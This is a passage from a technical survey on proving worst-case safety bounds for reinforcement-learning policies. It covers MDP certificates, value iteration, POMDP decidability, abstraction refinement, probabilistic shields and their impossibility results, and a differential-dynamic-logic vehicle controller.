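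So no action makes the expected next number higher than the current state's number. Choosing between actions at random averages their results, so it cannot do this either. The policy may use the history to pick an action, but the action's effect depends only on the current state. By induction over steps, the expected number after $n$ steps from $s_0$ is at most 0.25, whatever the policy. The bad state has the number 1 and no state has a negative number, so the probability of being in the bad state after $n$ steps is also at most 0.25. Runs never leave the bad state, and the bound holds for every $n$, so the probability of ever reaching it is at most 0.25.

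This is the induction from the gated counter, with an average in place of a hard limit. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) calls such an assignment of numbers a certificate. It shows that if $\mathcal{B}^{\max}(x) \le x$ in every state, where $\mathcal{B}^{\max}(x)$ is the right-hand side of the Bellman equations, then $x$ bounds the worst-case risk from every state. The proof uses the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which also implies that the smallest such $x$ is the smallest solution of the Bellman equations.

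The smallest solution is exact, because some policy attains it. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the general result that every finite MDP has an optimal policy that is memoryless and deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in a given state. The example has only four such policies, and if any policy exceeds a bound, at least one of these four does too.

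A worst policy picks a maximising action in each state, but not every choice among tied actions works. If $s_0$ also had an action "wait" that left the agent where it was, waiting would tie with b because it preserves the risk, but an agent that waited forever would never reach the bad state. The policy therefore has to pick maximising actions that also lead towards the bad state.

Waiting also gives the Bellman equations extra solutions, such as $x_0 = x_1 = 1$. *The Complexity of Graph-Based Reductions for Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) quotes a textbook result that the solution is unique once every state that cannot reach the target has the value 0. This holds in the original example but fails when the agent can wait. The extra solutions are all too high, so they are still valid upper bounds, though not very informative ones.

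A worst policy may not exist if the MDP is infinite. In a branching MDP, for example, the state is a population of objects that can grow without limit. *Greatest Fixed Points of Probabilistic Min/Max Polynomial Equations* (2015) gives a branching MDP where policies can bring the probability of reaching the target arbitrarily close to 1/2, but no policy of any kind achieves exactly 1/2.

### Computing the bound

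Value iteration starts with 1 for the bad state and 0 for every other state, then repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equations. After $k$ sweeps, each state's value is the highest probability, under any policy, of reaching the bad state from it within $k$ steps. For $s_0$ the sequence begins 0, 0.15, 0.15, 0.2025, so four sweeps are enough to refute "at most 0.2". According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, one sweep over $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions takes $O(|A||S|^2)$ operations, or fewer if each action has few possible results.

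The values approach the answer from below, so they do not prove an upper bound by themselves. A common shortcut is to stop when they barely change. In the example, a tool that stopped once no value moved by more than 0.01 would finish after eight sweeps with 0.2273 for $s_0$ and wrongly confirm "at most 0.23". *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) notes that stopping too early also affects practical benchmarks. To fix this, it also computes the probability that a run could still reach the target after $k$ steps, which yields an upper bound as well as the lower one.

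Linear programming looks for the smallest certificate directly. It needs one inequality for each action in each state:

$$\text{minimise } x_0 + x_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_0 \ge 0.2x_1,\;\; x_0 \ge 0.5x_1,\;\; x_1 \ge 0.1,\;\; x_1 \ge 0.3 + 0.7x_0.$$

The minimum is again $(3/13, 6/13)$. Computing it takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP, even though an MDP with two actions in each of 100 states has $2^{100}$ deterministic memoryless policies. *Value Iteration for Long-run Average Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) describes linear programming as quite slow in practice, and reports that value iteration performs much better on reachability in tools such as PRISM. PRISM and Storm, two widely used model checkers for MDPs, run value iteration by default.

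Some requirements concern the order of events, such as "never send the file after reading the secret". For these, the tools combine the MDP with a small automaton that tracks the relevant history, then run the same calculation on the combined model. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* gives the total computation time as polynomial in the size of the MDP but doubly exponential in the length of the formula that expresses the requirement.

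A model checker is a complicated program, and Chatterjee and colleagues list four ways it can go wrong: bugs, undetected unsoundness in its algorithms, rounding errors, and faults in third-party software. Checking a certificate is much simpler than finding one, since it takes one comparison per action and state. Chatterjee and colleagues proved in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that their certificates are sound, generated a verified checker from that proof, and extended Storm to produce the certificates. They then certified the reference results of a standard benchmark set. A verified checker removes the need to trust Storm, but not the need to trust the MDP.

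### Unknown transition probabilities

The 0.3 in the example might be an estimate. Write $p$ for the true probability that d leads to the bad state. The policy that always chooses b and d then has a risk from $s_0$ of

$$\frac{p}{1+p}.$$

This equals 0.25 at $p = 1/3$ and about 0.259 at $p = 0.35$. The claim "at most 0.25 for every policy" therefore holds for all $p$ up to $1/3$, and an error of five percentage points in one transition probability can make it false.

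A model of this kind, with constant but unknown transition probabilities, is a parametric Markov model. *Policies Grow on Trees* (Andriushchenko, Češka et al., 2024) notes that algorithms for parametric MDPs assume that the parameters do not change which transitions are possible. One such algorithm, parameter lifting, treats the choice of parameter values as a move in a game. In the worst case for a claim about every policy, the policy and the parameters both raise the risk, so the game reduces to an ordinary maximisation. If one parameter appears in several states, the calculation can let it take a different value in each. This is an over-approximation, so any bound it proves is still valid.

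A robust MDP generalises the idea by giving each action a set of possible distributions, from which an adversary picks. The calculation stays simple if the adversary picks independently for each state and action. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that computing the best policy against the adversary is NP-hard if the picks depend on one another.

### When the policy cannot see the state

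In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives an observation after each action but does not see the state. The argument for memoryless policies no longer applies, because the agent cannot act differently in two states that it cannot tell apart. At best, it can track a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states, and there may be infinitely many beliefs.

*Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) recounts the two main negative results. A 1989 paper by Anne Condon and Richard Lipton implies that no algorithm can separate the POMDPs in which some policy reaches a target with probability above 2/3 from those in which every policy stays below 1/3. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Condon showed in 2003 that no algorithm can compute the maximal probability of reaching the target for every POMDP, or even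 approximate it to within 1/3. If the target is the bad state, this maximal probability is the worst-case risk. An algorithm that could always tell whether every policy's risk is at most 1/2 would separate Condon and Lipton's two groups, so no such algorithm exists.

If some policy's risk exceeds the threshold, an algorithm can still eventually find such a policy by searching over longer and longer horizons. For any fixed number of steps, there are only finitely many deterministic policies, and the algorithm can compute the risk of each. But as with Pérez-Acle's programs, no general procedure can confirm that there is no violation.

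Two kinds of universal guarantee are unaffected by partial observation. One is that every policy has zero probability of reaching a bad state. A policy that gives every action a positive probability at every step could follow any path through the model, regardless of what it observes. The risk is therefore zero for all policies if and only if no path leads to a bad state, which a graph search can determine.

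The other comes from assuming that the policy can see the full state. A policy in a POMDP corresponds to a policy in the fully observed MDP that ignores the extra information, so the worst-case risk of the MDP is an upper bound for the POMDP, though it may be loose. Suppose a coin flip puts an agent in state L or R without revealing which, and the agent must press one of two buttons. The left button causes an accident in L and the right button causes one in R. Every policy that cannot see the state has a risk of 1/2. A policy that can see it might press the wrong button every time, so the fully observed bound is 1, which is too loose to prove that the risk is at most 0.6. However, this bound would remain valid even if the agent learned the hidden state through a channel the modeller overlooked.

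### Partially observed models that remain tractable

Several recent papers identify kinds of POMDP for which the worst-case risk can be approximated. In a revealing POMDP, each time the agent visits a state, it has a positive probability of learning exactly which state it is in, so its uncertainty keeps disappearing. *Revelations* (2024) shows that an algorithm can decide whether some policy in a revealing POMDP satisfies a parity objective (a general format for requirements on infinite runs) with probability 1. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) extends this to all probabilities, with an exponential-time algorithm that approximates the maximal probability of reaching a target or satisfying a parity objective. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) gives an exponential-time approximation of long-run averages for policies that keep the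 set of possible states within a chosen region.

Fijalkow and colleagues study POMDPs in which the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. Once an agent knows the state in such a POMDP, it can always keep track of it. The coin example belongs to this class if the agent observes whether an accident occurred, and so does any MDP where the agent sees its surroundings but doesn't know which of several fixed environments it is in. Their algorithm explores the tree of possible beliefs while maintaining a lower and an upper bound on the value, and they prove that the bounds get arbitrarily close. The algorithm takes triply exponential time, and nobody knows whether that much time is necessary.

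An approximation settles a threshold claim only if the true value is not too close to the threshold. If the worst-case risk is exactly 0.25, "at most 0.25" is true, but no approximation with an error margin can confirm it.

Restricting the policies also helps. A finite-state controller chooses its action based on the latest observation and which of $k$ memory nodes it is in. For fixed $k$ there are finitely many deterministic controllers, so the universal question is decidable. *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2022) states that finding the best one is NP-complete. Asadi and colleagues note that the problem becomes undecidable again if $k$ is not fixed and policies can use any finite amount of memory.

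### Covering a family of controllers with one model

A finite class can still contain far too many controllers to check one by one. The 2022 paper uses a small maze with four actions and six observations as its running example. With two memory nodes, a controller has eight options (an action and a next node) for each of twelve combinations of node and observation. That makes $8^{12}$ controllers, or about 69 billion.

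Abstraction refinement checks many members of such a family together. For controllers, the covering model is an MDP that lets the policy see the true state. If even the worst policy in this MDP is safe, every controller in the family is safe. If the worst policy is unsafe, the tool checks whether it always takes the same action in states that produce the same observation. If it does, it is a real controller and the universal claim is false. Otherwise, it relies on information that no controller has, and the result is inconclusive. The tool then picks an observation where the policy's actions differ, splits the family by what a controller does there, and repeats the check on each part.

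The method goes back to a technique for a single large model. In *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008), Chadha and Viswanathan merge similar states of an MDP to get a smaller one, and check that instead. If the smaller MDP violates the property, they test whether the original can reproduce the violation, and split some of the merged states if it cannot. Their counterexamples are small MDPs that violate the property, because a single bad run may have too little probability to refute a bound. Finding the smallest counterexample is NP-complete, but a polynomial-time algorithm finds one from which nothing more can be removed.

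The same loop can search for the best policy of a limited form. In *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025) limit the search to policies that a decision tree of bounded depth can represent. In their slippery maze example, the best policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth 4. The best tree of depth 2 averages 13.3 steps, which is a universal result about a policy class because no depth-2 tree does better. In a model with 1.5 million states, the tool reduced an existing tree from 236 inner nodes to 22 and lost less than 1% of its performance.

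Splitting a finite family must end, at the latest when each part has one member. Engineers who approximate a continuous system with a finite model have no such assurance. Gracia and Lahijanian (2026), in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*, give a condition under which refinement converges to the best controller with no remaining error. Models that allow a general set of distributions for each action satisfy this condition. The more familiar interval MDPs, which give only a range for each probability, do not guarantee this convergence.

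### Covering a family of environments

An engineer may also want a guarantee across many versions of an environment, such as rooms with the furniture in different places. *Policies Grow on Trees* combines the versions into a quotient MDP, in which each action can have the effect it has in any version. If the maximal probability of reaching the target in the quotient MDP is below $\lambda$, then the probability of reaching it is below $\lambda$ for every policy in every version.

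Suppose the four-state example has a second version, in which b leads to $s_1$ with probability 0.7 instead of 0.5, and d leads to the bad state with probability 0.1 instead of 0.3. The worst-case risk from $s_0$ is about 0.231 in the original and 0.189 in the new version, so "at most 0.25" holds in both. But the quotient can combine the new version of b with the old version of d, which gives a risk of $7/17$, or about 0.412. This exceeds 0.25, but no real environment changes in the middle of a run, so the check is inconclusive. Splitting the family into its two members and checking each one proves the claim.

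Claims about families differ in who gets to choose the policy.

| Claim | What an engineer may do | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Every policy is safe in every environment | Run any AI in any of them | Maximise the risk over actions and environments together, and split if the result is inconclusive |
| Each environment has some safe policy | Install a suitable policy once the environment is known | Find the safest policy for each environment |
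| One policy is safe in every environment | Install that policy without knowing the environment | Search for a policy that succeeds against an opponent who picks the environment |

The difference matters even in a single MDP. In the four-state example, the policy that always chooses a and c has a risk of 0.02, so some policy has a risk of at most 0.05, but not every policy does. If an AI chooses its own actions, the existence of a safe policy provides no protection unless something changes those actions at run time.

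Under partial observation, the two claims even differ in whether an algorithm can check them. Fijalkow and colleagues point out that algorithms can approximate the highest probability of avoiding a bad state in every POMDP. An algorithm can therefore estimate how safe the safest policy is, but no algorithm can estimate the highest probability that a policy reaches a bad state in every POMDP.

### Family sizes and running times

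The experiments in *Policies Grow on Trees* examine whether suitable policies exist for a family of MDPs, each representing a possible environment. A policy wins if it reaches a desired outcome, such as a robot delivering coffee to a desk, with at least the required probability. The tool turns the family into a game in which one player picks an action and an opponent then picks the environment that carries it out. If the first player still reaches the outcome with the required probability, its policy wins in every environment. If not, the tool uses the quotient MDP to test whether every environment lacks a winning policy, and splits the family if that test is also inconclusive.

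| Benchmark | MDPs in the family | Share with a winning policy | Running time | Speed-up over solving each MDP separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| obs-10-9 | about 400 million | 100% | 275 s | 1,166 (estimated) |
| dodge-3 | 94 million | 100% | 1,453 s | 1,129 (estimated) |
| rov-100 | about 20 million | 46.9% | 728 s | 52 (estimated) |
| dpm-10-b | about 100,000 | 22.2% | 78 s | 18 |
| rocks-6-4 | about 7,000 | 100% | 108 s | 0.2 |

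For dodge-3, 246 policies were enough to cover all 94 million MDPs. The results for rov-100 and dpm-10-b are closer to a universal safety guarantee. More than half of the MDPs in each have no winning policy, so the tool had to prove that no possible policy for those MDPs achieves the desired outcome with the required probability. If that outcome were an accident instead, the same proof would show that every policy keeps its probability below the threshold.

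The method is slow on rocks-6-4, where a robot has to visit four desks in unknown positions. A policy that passes through every cell of the room works for every member of the family. But the opponent in the game can keep moving a desk away from the robot, so the tool does not find this policy until it has split the family into very small parts. Solving each MDP separately was about five times faster. Andriushchenko and colleagues saw a similar problem in a benchmark called virus. The method's speed therefore depends on how much the members have in common, and the number of members predicts it poorly.

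Later work mostly looks for one policy that succeeds in every environment. Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, add partial observation. They repeatedly find the environment where the current policy does worst and adjust the policy to do better there, and they report results for families of more than a hundred thousand environments. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) uses abstraction refinement to check a candidate policy, either proving that it works in all environments or finding one where it fails. In both cases the proof covers every environment in the family but only one policy, so a new policy has to be checked again.

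## Shields that make any policy safe

With a limit of 0.05, the four-state MDP has safe policies, such as always choosing a and c, but also unsafe ones, so no universal guarantee holds. A shield checks each action a policy chooses and replaces those it does not allow. Let $T(\pi)$ be the policy that results when the shield corrects $\pi$. The shield makes it possible to prove instead that $T(\pi)$ is safe for every $\pi$, even if $\pi$ is unsafe by itself.

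A shield that ignored the policy and always chose a and c would satisfy this claim, but the policy would then be pointless. Heck and colleagues therefore state two requirements:

- **Safety:** $T(\pi)$ is safe for every policy $\pi$.
- **Maximal permissiveness:** $T(\pi) = \pi$ for every safe policy $\pi$, so the shield never interferes with a policy that was already safe.

Both requirements come from supervisory control theory, which *Supervisory control synthesis for multilevel DES with local buses* (2025) credits to papers that Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham published between 1982 and 1989. An engineer models a system as states and events, and a program called a supervisor may disable some of them, such as the start of a motor. According to *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020), the aim is a supervisor that is safe and maximally permissive,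 never disables an uncontrollable event, and never leaves the system unable to finish its task. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) traces shielding to a 2015 paper by Roderick Bloem and colleagues. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted shielding to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy by trial and error.

### Building a shield for a water tank

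Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Every second, a policy decides whether the inflow valve is open or closed. An open valve adds between 1 and 2 litres per second, and users draw between 0 and 1. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The tank must never overflow or run dry, so the level in whole litres has to stay between 1 and 99.

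This model contains no probabilities. It is a game in which the policy sets the valve and an opponent picks any inflow and outflow within the stated ranges. To build the shield, one first computes the largest set of states from which the policy can avoid a violation for ever. Start with the set $W_0$ of all states that are not violations, then repeatedly delete the states where every available action could lead outside the remaining set:

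$$W_{i+1} = \{\, s \in W_i : \text{some action in } s \text{ has all its possible results in } W_i \,\}.$$

A finite model has only finitely many states to delete, so the process ends with a set $W$ that no longer changes.

A state of the tank consists of the water level, the valve setting and how long the valve must keep that setting. If the valve must stay open for one more second at 98 or 99 litres, the level could rise by 2 and break the limit, so the first round deletes these states. The second round deletes the states with 96 or 97 litres and two seconds left, because the level could rise to 98 or 99 with one second left. Opening the valve at 94 litres could lead to the deleted state with 96 litres and two seconds left. If the valve opens at 93 litres, the level reaches at most 99 before the valve can close again.

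The shield allows an action only if all its possible results are in $W$, so it forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. It also forbids closing the valve when the tank holds less than 4 litres, since the tank could lose 3 litres in three seconds without inflow. The complete game has 602 states.

The safety proof uses the same induction as the gated counter, with "the state is in $W$" as the invariant. The system starts in $W$, and $W$ contains no violation. Every state in $W$ has at least one allowed action, because the computation deletes states that have none. Every allowed action leads back into $W$. The system therefore never leaves $W$, whatever the policy proposes.

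The proof of maximal permissiveness starts with the deleted states. From a state deleted in the first round, the opponent can cause a violation at the next step, whatever the policy does. From a state deleted in a later round, the opponent can force the game into a state deleted earlier. By induction, no policy can rule out a violation from any deleted state. The shield blocks only actions that could lead to a deleted state, so a safe policy never proposes a blocked action.

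Alshiekh and colleagues put the shield either before the policy, where it lists the allowed actions, or after it, where it corrects unsafe choices. A corrective shield works even with a policy already trained without a shield. But an agent trained with a corrective shield may keep proposing unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them, so the shield has to stay on after training.

### When some risk is unavoidable

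A classical shield of this kind blocks any action with even a tiny chance of eventually causing a violation. In the four-state MDP, every policy has some risk, so $W$ contains neither $s_0$ nor $s_1$. Heck and colleagues extend the classical shield to such cases by allowing only the safest actions, here a and c. Even with a limit of 0.25, which every policy in that MDP meets, this shield would forbid b and d.

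Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed a less strict rule, the $\delta$-shield. It gives each action a value, the risk that remains if the agent takes this action and then behaves as safely as possible. An action is allowed if

$$\delta \cdot (\text{value of the action}) \le \text{value of the safest action},$$

where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\delta = 1$ only the safest actions pass, and with $\delta = 0$ everything does.

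This rule does not limit the risk of a whole run, because it assumes at every step that the agent will be careful from then on. An example from Heck and colleagues has three rooms in a row. In each of the first two, the agent can choose a cautious action with no risk or a risky one with a 0.1 chance of an accident. The third room has an unavoidable 0.1 chance of an accident. The total risk is 0.1 if the agent is always cautious, 0.19 if it takes one risky action and 0.271 if it takes two. With a limit of 0.2, a good shield would allow one risky action but not both.

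A $\delta$-shield cannot do this. In both rooms the risky action has a value of 0.19 and the cautious one a value of 0.1, so the shield either allows both risky actions or blocks both. With $\delta = 0.5$ it allows both. With twenty such rooms instead of two, the same shield would let the risk rise to 0.89. To enforce the limit, a shield has to base its decisions on what the agent has already done.

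### Why no shield can be both safe and maximally permissive

Memory helps, but Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield, even with memory, is both safe and maximally permissive. In their MDP for a limit of 0.5, the agent first moves left or right at random, with probability 0.5 each. On either side, one action leads to the goal and the other to the bad state.

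Three policies are enough for the proof.

| Policy | Action on the left | Action on the right | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_L$ | bad | good | 0.5 |
| $\pi_R$ | good | bad | 0.5 |
| $\pi_{LR}$ | bad | bad | 1 |

Suppose a shield is maximally permissive. It must then allow the bad action on the left, because $\pi_L$ is safe, and on the right, because $\pi_R$ is safe. Now suppose the shield is applied to $\pi_{LR}$. If the agent is randomly sent left, the history and proposed action are the same as under $\pi_L$. If it is sent right, they are the same as under $\pi_R$. The shield therefore allows the bad action in both cases, so the shielded policy has a risk of 1 and the shield is not safe.

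The shield can observe only the path the agent takes, but the risk also depends on what the policy would have done on the other path. This does not matter in the classical case, because a single path that can end in a violation is enough to make a policy unsafe.

The same proof works for other limits with different first-step probabilities. For a limit of 0.1, the first step can lead left, right or directly to the bad state with probability 0.05 each, and to the goal with probability 0.85. Then $\pi_L$ and $\pi_R$ each have a risk of exactly 0.1, and $\pi_{LR}$ has a risk of 0.15.

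### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

A shield must therefore make some assumption about the paths it does not see. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on them. It adds up the extra risk along the observed path and allows a choice $d_{t+1}$ only if

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h_k)\,\bigl(Q_{\min}(s_k, d_{k+1}) - V_{\min}(s_k)\bigr) \;\le\; \lambda - V_{\min}(s_0).$$

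Here $\lambda$ is the limit, $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of the first $k$ steps of the path, $V_{\min}(s_k)$ is the lowest risk any policy can achieve from state $s_k$, and $Q_{\min}(s_k, d_{k+1})$ is the lowest risk any policy can achieve after the choice $d_{k+1}$. If the sum would exceed the limit, the shield substitutes the safest action.

The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible elsewhere. It allows a choice only once the agent has been careful enough to make up for this:

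$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h_k)\,\bigl(V_{\max}(s_k) - Q_{\max}(s_k, d_{k+1})\bigr) \;\ge\; V_{\max}(s_0) - \lambda.$$

In the three rooms with a limit of 0.2, both shields work well. Suppose the agent proposes a risky action in both rooms. The optimistic shield allows the first, which uses up 0.09 of the available 0.1, and blocks the second. The pessimistic shield blocks the first, then allows the second because the cautious move has freed up 0.081 and the second action requires only 0.071. Either way, the total risk is 0.19. In the fork, both shields fail. The optimistic shield allows the bad action on both sides, for a risk of 1, and the pessimistic shield blocks it on both sides, although allowing it on one would have been safe.

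Saturated shields lie between these extremes. They are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed any further policy. In the fork, one saturated shield allows the bad action only on the left and another allows it only on the right. A third allows it on each side with probability up to one half. No saturated shield is more permissive than another, so someone has to choose which safe policies to give up.

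| Shield | Safe for every policy? | Interference with safe policies |
|---|---|---|
| $\delta$-shield | No | Possible |
| Optimistic | No, but the choices on any one path fit some safe policy | None |
| Pessimistic | Yes | Possible while the observed choices also fit an unsafe policy |
| Saturated | Yes | As little as safety permits, though the choice of policies is open |

Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields always exist but give no algorithm that computes one directly. Instead, they approach one step by step, starting with a shield that allows only the safest actions. They then go through a log of choices that the agent wanted to make in particular situations, and allow each one if the worst policy permitted by the larger shield would still meet the limit. Allowing earlier choices can leave too little room under the limit for later ones, so the result depends on the order of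 the log.

The log can also grow while the agent is running, provided that the shield changes only between episodes. Suppose the shield changed during an episode in the fork. Whether chance sent the agent left or right, the update would allow the bad action the agent proposed there, since allowing one bad action is safe. The agent's overall risk would again be 1, even though every version of the shield was safe by itself.

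### How much the shields allow in practice

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a slippery corridor with a pit, a power management problem and two drone delivery tasks, the largest with about 87,000 states. The table below shows results for an agent that maximises its reward and ignores safety. Each cell gives the risk with the shield, followed by the share of proposed actions that the shield allowed. The $\delta$-shield here is a variant that compares risks by their difference, because the original rule blocks every risky action whenever a zero-risk action exists.

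| Benchmark and limit | Risk with no shield | Safest actions only | $\delta$-shield | Built from a log | Built while running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 0.1 | 0.125 | 0; 2.0% | 0; 2.0% | 0.100; 20.2% | 0.100; 20.4% |
| Power management, 0.05 | 0.479 | 0; 77.1% | 0.479; 100% | 0.050; 84.8% | 0.047; 83.9% |
| Drone, 0.2 | 0.240 | 0; 20.7% | 0.240; 100% | 0.200; 65.6% | 0.160; 53.8% |
| Larger drone task, 0.2 | 0.912 | 0; 16.0% | 0.139; 91.5% | 0.200; 74.3% | 0.197; 73.3% |

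The $\delta$-shield often had no effect or blocked every risk. In the larger drone task, it happened to meet the limit while allowing more actions than the safe shields, but nothing guaranteed that it would. The pessimistic shield was almost as strict as the classical one. The constructed shields did not always improve on the classical shield either. For an agent that moved at random in the first drone task, they all allowed about 72% of actions. The constructed shields made at least 700 decisions per second, which is fast enough for simulation, and used less than 500 MB of extra memory.

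### Asking the agent to declare its risk

The impossibility theorem concerns shields that receive only the history and the proposed choice. The shield in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) also requires the agent to declare, with each action, a risk budget for every state that might come next. The agent's starting budget equals the limit. The shield accepts a declaration if the average of the declared budgets, weighted by the states' probabilities, is no higher than the current budget and no declared budget is below the lowest risk achievable from its state.

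In the fork, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5 and must divide it before learning which way it will go. It can declare 1 for the left and 0 for the right, which permits $\pi_L$, or the reverse, which permits $\pi_R$. The policy $\pi_{LR}$ would need a budget of 1 on both sides, and these average to 1, which exceeds 0.5. The safety proof resembles the one for certificates in an MDP, where the expected next number can never exceed the current one, except that here the agent chooses the numbers as it goes.

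Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every memoryless policy is safe in the extended model, where the state includes the current budget. They also prove that the best policy in that model earns almost as much reward as the best safe policy in the original MDP. However, the agent must be able to declare budgets, so a finished policy that outputs only actions would need an extra component to declare them.

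### Shields built from data

These results assume that the transition probabilities are known exactly. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a shield's safety depends on the accuracy of its model. In their Pac-Man experiments, they estimated the ghosts' movements by counting their moves in smaller mazes. An estimate that is slightly too low can make a shield unsafe.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces each estimated probability with an interval. The width depends on the number of samples, and the intervals are wide enough that all of them contain the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. The agent declares budgets as before, but the shield checks them against the worst probabilities within the intervals. This guarantees, with 95% confidence, that every policy that complies with the shield keeps its risk within the limit.

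The remaining 5% is the chance that the data were misleading, not the share of policies that are unsafe. If all the intervals are correct, the bound holds for every compliant policy. If one is wrong, the bound may fail for many of them. Within the robust model, the bound also holds if the probabilities change during a run, as long as they stay inside the intervals.

The experiments used two variants each of a media streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The robust shields met the required safety level, while shields built from point estimates often missed it at small and moderate sample sizes. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so the proof is much stronger evidence than the tests. With few samples, the robust shields reduced the agent's reward, and in one Pac-Man variant the intervals were at first too wide to build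 any shield that met the limit.

Sampling cannot show that an event is impossible, so the method also needs either a list of the possible transitions or a known minimum probability for any transition that exists.

Other recent methods provide weaker guarantees. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) builds a shield from a fixed dataset, also with intervals. The shield applies the limit separately in each state, without counting past risk. In the three rooms, with a limit of 0.2, this rule would allow both risky actions even with a perfect model, since each has a value of 0.19. The shield still improved average and worst-case performance in most of the paper's experiments, particularly when data were scarce.

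Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the probabilities while the agent is learning and update the shield every 1,000 episodes. A cautious shield can block the actions that would provide data showing they are safe, so 5% of the agent's training steps are random actions that bypass the shield. There is therefore no universal guarantee during training. In an aircraft task, the final policies were unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, although the limit in each state was 5%.

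Their shield also looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. In one task, the agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. The more rewarding road is dangerous. With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, the final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes, and with 100 steps or more it was unsafe in none.

### What the model must still get right

Another way to deal with uncertain probabilities is to remove them. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a tool that lets engineers replace chance events with an opponent's choices, as in the water tank. The result then depends on which events are possible, but not on how likely each one is. If the inflow to the tank could reach 3 litres per second instead of 2, opening the valve at 93 litres might bring the level to 102 before the shield could close it.

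In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, an observation that contradicts the model moves the game into a "paradise state", which counts as a permanent win. The shield then allows every action. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only environments that fit the model, but it removes the protection as soon as the model proves wrong. An engineer could instead use the same observation to trigger an emergency stop.

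The model only needs to describe what affects safety. Jansen and colleagues left out the rest, and their models were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than full ones. But the shield then needs a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the smaller model. In Pranger and Könighofer's tool, the user writes this function in Python. An error in it would make the shield apply the rules for the wrong state, so the function belongs to the trusted base, along with the list of bad states. A vehicle's position and speed vary continuously, so the function also has to round each measurement to one of finitely many states, and the model must account for the detail lost in rounding.

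## A vehicle controller proved safe before it is trained

If a vehicle's speed and position are real numbers instead of rounded values, even its possible states are uncountable. The vehicle also keeps moving between decisions. One proof can still cover every policy in a large class, and engineers can complete it before anyone trains a policy.

### A program that includes the physics

Suppose a car approaches an obstacle on a straight road. At least once every $\varepsilon$ seconds, its controller chooses between braking at rate $b$ and accelerating at rate $A$. The car must never go past the obstacle. André Platzer's differential dynamic logic (dL) can express the whole problem as one formula:

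$$\text{Init} \rightarrow [(\text{Ctrl};\ \text{Plant})^*]\ d \ge 0,$$

$$\text{Ctrl} = (a := -b)\ \cup\ (?G;\ a := A),$$

$$\text{Plant} = t := 0;\ \{d' = -v,\ v' = a,\ t' = 1\ \&\ t \le \varepsilon \wedge v \ge 0\}.$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the obstacle, $v$ is the speed and $t$ is a clock. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an almost identical model of a train that must stop before the end of its permitted track.

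In Ctrl, $\cup$ marks a choice, and the test $?G$ lets the car accelerate only if condition $G$ is true. Plant describes the motion, in which the distance shrinks at rate $v$, the speed changes at rate $a$, and at most $\varepsilon$ seconds pass before the next decision. The star means that this cycle can repeat any number of times. As *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains, $[\alpha]P$ means that $P$ is true in every state that $\alpha$ reaches. So the formula means that a car that starts in a state satisfying Init never passes the obstacle.

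The program does not specify which action the controller takes when $G$ is true. A proof about all the program's runs therefore covers every policy that accelerates only when $G$ is true, whether it is a neural network, a human driver or a series of coin tosses. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) calls such a program a control envelope.

KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for this logic. It proves that a formula is true in every state, so one proof covers all the speeds, distances and brake strengths that satisfy Init. *Implicit and Explicit Proof Management in KeYmaera X* (2021) describes a proof in progress as a conclusion and a list of open subgoals. The proof is complete when the list is empty.

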